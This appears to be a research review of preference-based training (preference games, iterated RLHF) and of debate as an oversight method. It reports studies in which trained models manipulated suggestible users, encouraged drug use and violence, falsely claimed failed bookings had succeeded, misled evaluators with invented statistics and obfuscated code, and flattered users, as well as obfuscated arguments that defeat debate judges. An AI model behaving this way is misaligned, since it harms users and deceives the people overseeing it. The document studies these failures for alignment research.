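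The third row has a stable pair, in which people are evenly split and the policy gives each answer half the time. Unpenalised retraining never reaches it because the policy switches completely whenever the majority changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a similar obstacle for reward models. The usual proof that retraining converges assumes that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data, but a small change in a reward model can greatly change the policy that training produces.

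Retraining can be unstable even when people's preferences don't change. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies models that help generate their own next round of training data. When updates are large and most samples are self-generated, the policy can oscillate if preferences form a cycle, or collapse to an extreme if preferences are strongly ordered. So oscillation alone doesn't show that a model is changing what people want.

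Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a closely related feedback loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. A model generates several candidates, users pick one, and developers retrain the model on the picks. Users' tastes then shift towards what the new model produces on average. When training uses only the picks, an item with a large enough head start comes to dominate the model's output, and users' tastes settle on it.

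They tested this with an image generator and ten categories of pictures. Simulated users who began by preferring airplanes raised the share of airplane pictures from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the users began by preferring cats, cat pictures came to dominate instead. But when 90 percent of each training set came from a fixed, balanced collection of real images, the output stayed close to balanced in both cases.

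Wei and colleagues also prove that enough fixed data guarantees a single long-run outcome, but their condition is far stricter than what they tested. Under the experiment's settings, it would allow only about one training example in ten billion to come from users' picks. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain the stability they observed in the experiment with 10 percent, which also depends on their assumption about how tastes change.

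### What fresh labels reward

The obvious response to changing preferences is to keep collecting new labels, because old ones become a poor guide. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system closely aligned with people's past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as their circumstances change. Fixed labels would also prevent a model from responding when people learn something and change their minds for good reasons.

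New labels reflect these changes but don't show what caused them. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a reward model may not undo harmful influence, because people may sincerely ask for more of what influenced them. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will say in a new survey that he wants to see more of them.

New labels can also reward a policy for changing people's preferences. Suppose 40 percent of people prefer A to B, and A is habit-forming. Each round in which the model answers A adds 10 percentage points to that share, while answering B changes nothing. Always answering B satisfies 60 percent of people in every round. Always answering A satisfies 40 percent in the first round and 90 percent in the sixth, averaging 65 percent over the six rounds. A developer who chooses the policy with the higher average approval will therefore choose B if they measure one round and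 A if they measure all six.

A policy trained on a preference game that restarts with new labels each round wouldn't learn this strategy. B has the majority at the start, so the policy answers B and nobody's preferences change. The incentive to change them appears when developers select for approval over a longer period, for example by training on long conversations or by choosing between versions of a model based on months of user ratings.

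Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with one possible, irreversible change in preferences. If the average reward attainable after the change exceeds the best attainable without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. Shorter planning removes that incentive but can leave out the long-term costs of other kinds of influence, as it does with clickbait.

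A model's influence on users' preferences could build up without any long-term planning. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests that users may favour traits such as warmth or optimism, and that their preferences may drift towards what models already do. Training on new user preferences could then strengthen those traits in every round. Users may stop liking a trait when it becomes extreme, which would limit how far it grows.

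New labels can also fail when people's preferences stay the same. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study reward models that developers retrain on the current policy's outputs. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses can reinforce the error. Gauthier et al. add a penalty that accounts for how the policy's outputs will affect the next reward model, and report that it prevents this collapse in simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

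That remedy assumes that what is good for people is fixed and that the reward model can be wrong about it. When people's preferences change, the reward model may describe the new ones accurately, and there may be no error to correct.

### What "non-Markovian preferences" means

Swamy and colleagues claim that self-play can handle "non-Markovian" preferences, meaning preferences based on a whole course of action instead of a sum over its separate steps. The term does not refer to preferences that change over time.

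In their test, simulated robots had to earn as much reward as possible during the first three quarters of a task while keeping their reward in the last quarter below a limit. A reward model that scores each step separately has trouble representing this rule. Robots trained with self-play learned to take advantage of the lack of a limit in the first three quarters, while those trained with the reward model often struggled to. The rule stayed the same throughout training.

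In self-play, the reward changes from round to round only because the policy faces a new opponent. Including a person's changing preferences in the courses of action being compared wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone would still have to compare a history in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist with one in which he doesn't, and the two versions of Bob would disagree about which is better.

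### Models that learn to target suggestible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models learn when user approval is the training signal. Language models played the users and rated each response positive or negative. The researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these ratings with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad.

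The experiments used four kinds of conversation: therapy, travel and other bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had been safety-trained. In the therapy conversations, for example, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted support for them. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

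The advice conversations come closest to changing preferences. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the model's later responses more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and earlier behaviour, and gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions indicated that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the effect persisted when the descriptions did not indicate this.

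This experiment did not use a preference game, but a game could have the same problem. A policy can respond differently to different prompts, so the game is in effect solved separately for each kind of prompt. If suggestible users can't be told apart from everyone else, the preferences of the other 98 percent outweigh theirs. But if their messages reveal who they are, and the preferences for those messages come from their own ratings, then only their preferences count for those prompts, and being a small minority doesn't protect them.

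The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 percent of the training set. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, though, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed little change.

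No real users took part, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward such behaviour. But it shows that a model can learn to single out a small group, and that an average over all users may not reveal this.

### How people rate conversations that may weaken their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

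About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Most of these cases show only that harm was possible. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations.

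The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values were rated below average, perhaps because many users expressed regret in the same conversation.

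These ratings don't prove that people prefer to have their judgement weakened. Users who leave ratings may not be typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. The automatic classification was also rough. More than 95 percent of its labels fell within one level of a human label, but the scale had only four levels.

In a test more relevant to judge models, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, designed to invite responses that take over the user's judgement. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and selected among them using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more responses made little difference to how often the selected one took over the user's judgement. A preference game that used this model as its judge would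 probably do little to discourage such responses.

Other studies have measured changes in people's views more directly. Wei and colleagues cite research in which people who used a biased AI writing assistant later shifted their own opinions on the topic. They also cite a 2026 study which found that help from a language model systematically alters the meaning of what people write. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an older experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed.

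Each of these studies covers only part of the feedback loop. None retrained a model on preferences that the same model had changed, so they can't show how strong the loop is in deployed systems.

### Governing how preferences change

Fixed reference data is the most concrete remedy. Wei and colleagues designed a mixture of real images to protect four categories that would otherwise have become rare. After 20 rounds, each category still made up more than 8 percent of the output, even though two thirds of the training data came from users' picks. But somebody had to choose which categories to protect, just as somebody has to choose the preferences in the privileged-reward standard.

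Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern how preferences change instead of trying to prevent all influence. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. In their proposal, a system tries to improve people's well-being while respecting five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement requires that people don't strongly reject what happened when they look back on it.
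- Bounded influence limits how far a system can move people's preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making factual errors worse when those errors shape what people want.
- Empowerment under uncertainty keeps people's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Requiring reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he approves of his conversion afterward. Requiring epistemic integrity would probably rule out the conversion, since it depends on false beliefs. That requirement would protect Alice less if the assistant changed how much she cared about her health without misinforming her.

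Bounded influence applies most directly to the example in which 51 percent of people prefer A. Suppose developers allow that share to move at most 5 points from where it would be without the model. In the first round, the policy can answer A up to 75 percent of the time, which raises the share to 56 percent. It must then give both answers equally often to keep the share there, although a clear majority now prefers A. The constraint keeps preferences from drifting without limit, but the policy satisfies fewer people than it would without the constraint.

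Kanwal and Tran also limit the total influence, which is the sum of the distances from the baseline in every round. In this example, the total grows by 5 points a round, so the policy would eventually exceed any fixed limit unless it moved people back towards their original preferences. They leave open how to set the limits, how to measure the distance, and what baseline to use. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. They warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The proposal is a formal sketch, and they report no experiments.

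Developers could first measure the model's influence by randomly delaying some people's access to it and collecting the same comparisons from them as from its users. A growing difference between the two groups would suggest that the model was changing preferences, although users could also influence people who were still waiting. Training only on the waiting group's labels would weaken the feedback loop, but it would exclude users who had changed their minds because they learned something true from the model.

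## When people prefer what looks right to what is right

Even if people's preferences never changed and every rater reported them honestly, a preference model would record only which answers people choose. People can choose an answer that is false or bad for them, and the objective of a preference game has no term for whether an answer is true or good for them.

### A polished error against a plain answer

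Suppose a shop takes 20 percent off a price and then another 20 percent off the result, and a user asks for the total discount. Answer A gives only the correct figure, 36 percent. Answer B gives 40 percent, with a friendly explanation of how the two discounts add up. If 60 percent of raters miss the error and choose B, then B is the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always gives answer B.

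This can make a model less truthful than before training. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer, A, 90 percent of the time. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the game raises the share of wrong answers from 10 to 23 percent, and reward-model RLHF raises it to 87 percent. The difference again comes from how strongly each method responds at the same penalty. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for summarisation, the game also gives the wrong answer more than 99.9 percent of the time.

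Recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't help. Under the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), adding independent judges makes a majority more likely to be right if each judge is right more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. Here a single rater picks the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 raters picks it 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

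A better preference model doesn't help either. With enough data, it only predicts more accurately that raters favor the wrong answer 60–40. On another question, 60 percent of raters might choose the polished answer because it is correct. The payoffs would match those in the discount example, so no objective that uses only those payoffs can select the correct answer in both cases.

Giving raters more information would help. If one in five of the mistaken raters caught the error with a calculator, B's share would fall from 60 to 48 percent, and both the unpenalised equilibrium and a policy that maximises a scalar reward would switch entirely to A.

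### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In the discount example, the raters' mistake stays the same. Training could also teach a model to write answers whose errors are harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of this with real people.

They used two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from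 the model before or after RLHF.

For question answering, the researchers trained with two reward models. One imitated evaluators who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

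| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, untimed evaluators | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column is the false-positive rate, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1 and 18.3 percent, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60 percent more of the wrong outputs.

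After the model was trained on the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time on a two-choice question, which is worse than guessing. They had done better than chance on the same model before RLHF. Raters who judge a model's first answers reasonably well can therefore judge its answers poorly once it has been trained on their approval.

Comments from the evaluators suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or inconsistent. Afterwards, they were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators therefore had to rely on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

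In programming, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward rather than the training algorithm.

The study was limited to two tasks and to models that are small by current standards. Its evaluators judged one output at a time instead of comparing two, and none of its models were trained with a preference game. But a game based on the same evaluators' preferences would also favour an argument that most of them wrongly found convincing.

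### When raters prefer agreement

In the discount example, raters want the right answer but fail to identify it. Sycophancy is harder to fix because a rater may prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, whether or not it is true.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a trained model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The following quantity measures the raters' bias on such a prompt:

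B = E[log(P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / P(y₀ ≻ y₁))]

Here y₁ is a response that agrees, y₀ is one that corrects, and both come from the reference policy. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds and the KL penalty is strong, reward-model RLHF increases agreement when B is positive and reduces it when B is negative.

The same calculation for a preference game uses the share of raters who choose the agreeing response instead of the log-odds. With a strong penalty, the game increases agreement if that share averages more than one half. It can therefore have the opposite effect to reward-model RLHF. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the correction by 60 to 40, and the tenth is so crude that it loses by 99 to 1. The average share is 54 percent, so the game increases agreement, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so reward-model RLHF reduces it. If nine in ten instead lose by 60 to 40 and the tenth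 wins by 99 to 1, the game reduces agreement and RLHF increases it. The methods differ in this way only when τ is above about 10, far higher than in the experiments described so far. At ordinary penalties, both methods increase agreement in both cases, so the game offers no general protection against sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Optimising for these scores, by choosing the highest-scoring of several responses, made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest, and both effects grew with the number of responses.

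Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change that would prevent training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. They did not test this in training. A preference game could use a similar penalty. If the user in the discount example had suggested 40 percent, a penalty of slightly more than 0.1 on B's payoff would make the equilibrium policy answer A. But applying the penalty requires knowing that the user is wrong, and the comparisons don't provide that information.

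### How much sycophancy comes from preference data

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human preferences explain less of the problem than researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with users is often appropriate because they are often right. They used a language model to rate how agreeable responses were in three human preference datasets and to judge whether each user's claim was valid. On a test set, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human experts' about 93 percent of the time.

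| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and many of the positive ones occur where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena's result in the last column is more worrying. People there vote on answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. The result fits their conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

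A preference game can also produce a lot of sycophancy when the average gap is small. On each prompt, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives the answer that a majority prefers, even if the majority is narrow. The amount of sycophancy therefore depends on how many prompts have a majority for the sycophantic answer, and an average over thousands of different prompts doesn't show that.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested automated judges, which supply the preferences in most preference games. They asked a judge to grade responses on values such as empathy and supportiveness, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the grades. The model's inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the grading criteria played down the same values. They had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement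 and sometimes lowered it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears during training. They tested every published checkpoint of three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. After that stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others and left one unchanged.

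This is compatible with the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, since increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. But it doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Other language models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples after going through preference training themselves, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues could not measure that indirect influence. Larger models may also behave differently.

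These results make the reference policy important in preference games. If a model already agrees with a false belief 80 percent of the time and raters are evenly split between agreement and correction, it will still agree 80 percent of the time at the regularised equilibrium. A strong KL penalty would preserve much of the sycophancy from earlier training even if most raters preferred the correction.

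### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

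The testing process is at least as relevant to preference games. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and trusted the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

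A preference game is designed to achieve a high win rate among users. If developers had used those users' choices as the payoffs, the game would probably have favoured the new version over the old one. The approval OpenAI measured before the full release had also favoured the new version. The problem became clear to the company only afterwards, from early usage and internal signals that included user feedback.

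### Truthfulness scores of game-trained models

Early results on RLHF and truthfulness were discouraging. *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reported that accuracy on it fell by an average of 25 percent during RLHF, and that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop.

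Three studies of preference games report scores on the same benchmark. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces INPO, a self-play method that learns from the winner and loser of each comparison without estimating win rates. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested SPPO, and Wu, Huang and colleagues compared INPO and SPPO with their own multiplayer game. The baselines use DPO, which assumes the Bradley–Terry formula and so implicitly fits a scalar reward.

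| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | Preference games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4 | 60.7 | SPPO 63.0, INPO 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.9 | 67.9 and 70.9 | SPPO 70.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.8 | 71.2 | SPPO 71.5, INPO 71.2, multiplayer 70.3 to 71.4 |

The games did better on Llama. On Mistral, the result depends on the baseline. SPPO beat the researchers' own version of iterative DPO but scored slightly below one trained by the company Snorkel. On Gemma, the games and DPO were about level. With 817 questions, the sampling error on each score is roughly 1.7 points, so only the Llama gap is clearly larger than the error. None of the three tables includes RLHF with a separately trained reward model.

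On Gemma, the choice of loss function mattered more than whether the method used a game. SimPO, a relative of DPO, lowered the score from 70.8 to 63.4.

Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are similarly mixed. Three rounds of DPO lowered the Mistral model's score from 41.9 to 32.3, while SPPO, a game-theoretic method, left it at 42.7. On Llama, the game-theoretic method INPO offered no advantage, scoring 80.8 to DPO's 81.3.

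TruthfulQA is also a weak test of truthfulness, particularly in multiple-choice form. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6 percent accuracy without seeing the questions, higher than any score in the table. *Judging by the cover* finds that true answers tend to be longer and more cautious, and that 25 percent of them open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones. Preference training that made a model favour long, cautious answers could therefore raise its score without making it more truthful.

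*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, describes a related flaw in which a model shown all the options at once can sometimes succeed by picking the odd one out. It also offers a revised version.

Wu, Sun and colleagues may also have trained their models on test questions. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, and Tsai and colleagues note that some of its prompts come from TruthfulQA. The DPO baselines were trained on the same prompts, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the gain over the original model.

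Even a perfect multiple-choice test would miss the problem that Wen and colleagues found, because a model can pick the true option from a list and still defend a false claim persuasively when asked an open question. Testing for this problem requires people to check a model's answers against known facts before and after game-theoretic training, which none of the three studies did.

### When comparisons do track quality

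The best defence of learning from preferences is that people often recognise the better answer. Reward models scored corrections above agreement on most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tested, and the preference-trained Llama models improved on TruthfulQA with every method the researchers used.

The game works well when most raters are right. If 60 percent of raters had noticed the error in the discount example, the unpenalised equilibrium would always have given the correct answer, even though the other 40 percent missed the error.

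This defence applies to questions where most raters know the better answer or can recognise it. It is weaker for specialised questions and popular misconceptions, where a mistaken majority may outvote the raters who know better. It also depends on raters staying reliable as the policy changes, and in the experiments by Wen and colleagues they did not.

### More time and better tools

Giving raters more information addresses the cause of the problem and works with any objective. A small improvement can be enough if the raters are nearly evenly split, as the calculator example shows.

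But time and tools have not always been enough. The programming evaluators could run the code they were judging, but after RLHF they still accepted nearly half of the incorrect programs. In question answering, training with a reward model that imitated untimed evaluators also led to misleading answers. That reward model may have imitated its evaluators badly, so extra time might still help. But the result shows that careful judgments collected once, before training, may not protect against errors that training later makes harder to spot.

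Developers could instead have raters check the trained policy's own answers between rounds, with enough time to verify sources. Developers could also include questions with known answers and give less weight to raters who do badly on them. Debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a judge, is another way to help people find errors.

Better information helps less with sycophancy, because a rater who knows the user is wrong may still prefer the kinder response. Developers would then need to ask a different question, such as "Which response is more accurate?" instead of "Which response do you prefer?" Community Alignment's low scores for sycophancy suggest that sycophancy can depend on who rates the responses and how.

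### Using correctness in place of preference

For some tasks, developers can check answers directly instead of asking people which is better. They can run a program against a full set of tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a version of DPO that pairs correct responses with incorrect ones, so the preferred response in each pair is chosen for being correct rather than for being popular.

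A preference game can use correctness in the same way. If a correct answer always beats an incorrect one, and two correct or two incorrect answers tie, then without a KL penalty every equilibrium policy gives only correct answers. But a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one has the same result, so the game adds nothing here, as with any judge that scores each response separately.

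The check has to be thorough. When Wen and colleagues based each program's reward on only two easy tests, their model learned to write incorrect programs that looked acceptable. Training on all of the tests avoided most of that problem.

Rewarding correct answers on checkable questions may also fail to stop a model from behaving worse on other questions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues examined several models, including OLMo 3, whose final training stage used verifiable rewards. During that stage, its tendency to echo users' opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research rose by 11.7 points, more than preference training added in any of their nine comparisons. They did not establish why.

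Many requests have a part that can be checked and a part that depends on taste. Someone who asks about a medicine needs the right dose and may also want a reassuring tone. Developers could first reject every response with the wrong dose and then use people's preferences to choose among the rest. That would prevent good style from making up for an error, but only if the check can detect the error.

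## How debate differs as a game for oversight

Debate is a proposal for judging answers to questions that have no test suite or known answer to check against. Like a preference game, it is a two-player zero-sum game in which developers can train models by self-play, but in debate the players criticise each other's answers before the judge decides.

### The two games side by side

| | Preference game | Debate |
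|---|---|---|
| What each player submits | A response to the prompt | An answer, then arguments for it and objections to the opponent's case |
| What the judge sees | The prompt and two responses | The question, both answers and the whole exchange |
| How a player wins | The judge prefers its response | The judge decides that it gave the more truthful and useful information |
| What the equilibrium should guarantee | No other policy wins more than half the time | Both players tell the truth, provided that lies are harder to defend than to refute |

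In a preference game, the judge only compares the players' answers. In the example of two successive 20 percent discounts, 60 percent of raters chose the wrong total of 40 percent, and a preference game records that choice. In a debate, the player defending the correct answer, 36 percent, could point out that a $100 item costs $80 after the first cut and $64 after the second. If this convinces a third of the raters who had chosen wrongly, support for the wrong answer falls from 60 to 40 percent.

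A player in a debate also needs a more complicated strategy. Horwitz and colleagues write the payoffs of a preference game as a matrix with one entry for each pair of responses. A matrix for a debate would need an entry for each pair of plans for arguing, and each plan has to cover every objection the opponent might raise.

The minimax theorem applies to both games. In debate, it guarantees only that, with a particular judge, some way of arguing does not lose on average to any other. Whether that way of arguing is truthful depends on how the judge responds to arguments.

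### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

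"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both debaters always choose their strongest point, its outcome is evidence of who would win overall.

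The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. They acknowledge that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long it takes. In the table, H is the judge's yes-or-no verdict on a question q, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

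| Statements in the debate | Alice can win if | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| One, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| One by Alice, then one by Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

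For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. A judge can easily test whether one number is prime but can't test all of the more than 10³⁰ numbers in that range. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice splits it again. After 100 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

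This works because Bob always knows which half contains the error. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows its procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since real models and human judges meet neither condition.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports only one formal experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to a neural network that acted as judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time, or 74.4 percent if its opponent did not have to commit to a digit in advance. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them,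 so the experiment did not test whether a judge can detect false statements.

Irving and colleagues also worried that, during training, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would not help, because they could agree on a consistent lie.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

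Bob might know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in *Debate update* (2020), when they tested debate on physics questions with human judges and debaters. They found remedies for several other tricks. For instance, they countered the use of ambiguous wording with cross-examination, in which the opponent questioned a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. They found no remedy for the first problem, which they call obfuscated arguments.

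An obfuscated argument has many steps, a few of which are wrong, and neither debater can tell which ones. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Standard tests show it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which, because knowing that would help to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so different, but in their physics debates they could not tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

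Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the error 1 percent of the time. Otherwise, the argument looks exactly like a sound one of the same length. The honest debater can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument.

Such arguments are not hard to construct. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then defend that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, they have either reached a true claim or accumulated enough false ones to prove almost anything.

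Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough, or robust enough to a few errors, for debaters to find any fatal flaw with the computation available in training. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

### The prover–estimator reply

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the honest opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He states how likely each is to be true, and Alice chooses one where she thinks his estimate is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a human can judge what remains. In the last round, Alice's reward is

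a · (h − p)

Here p is Bob's probability that the claim is true, and h is 1 if the human judges it true and 0 otherwise. Alice sets a to +1 if she thinks Bob's estimate is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if she accepts it. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, a similar reward compares Bob's new estimates with his previous ones.

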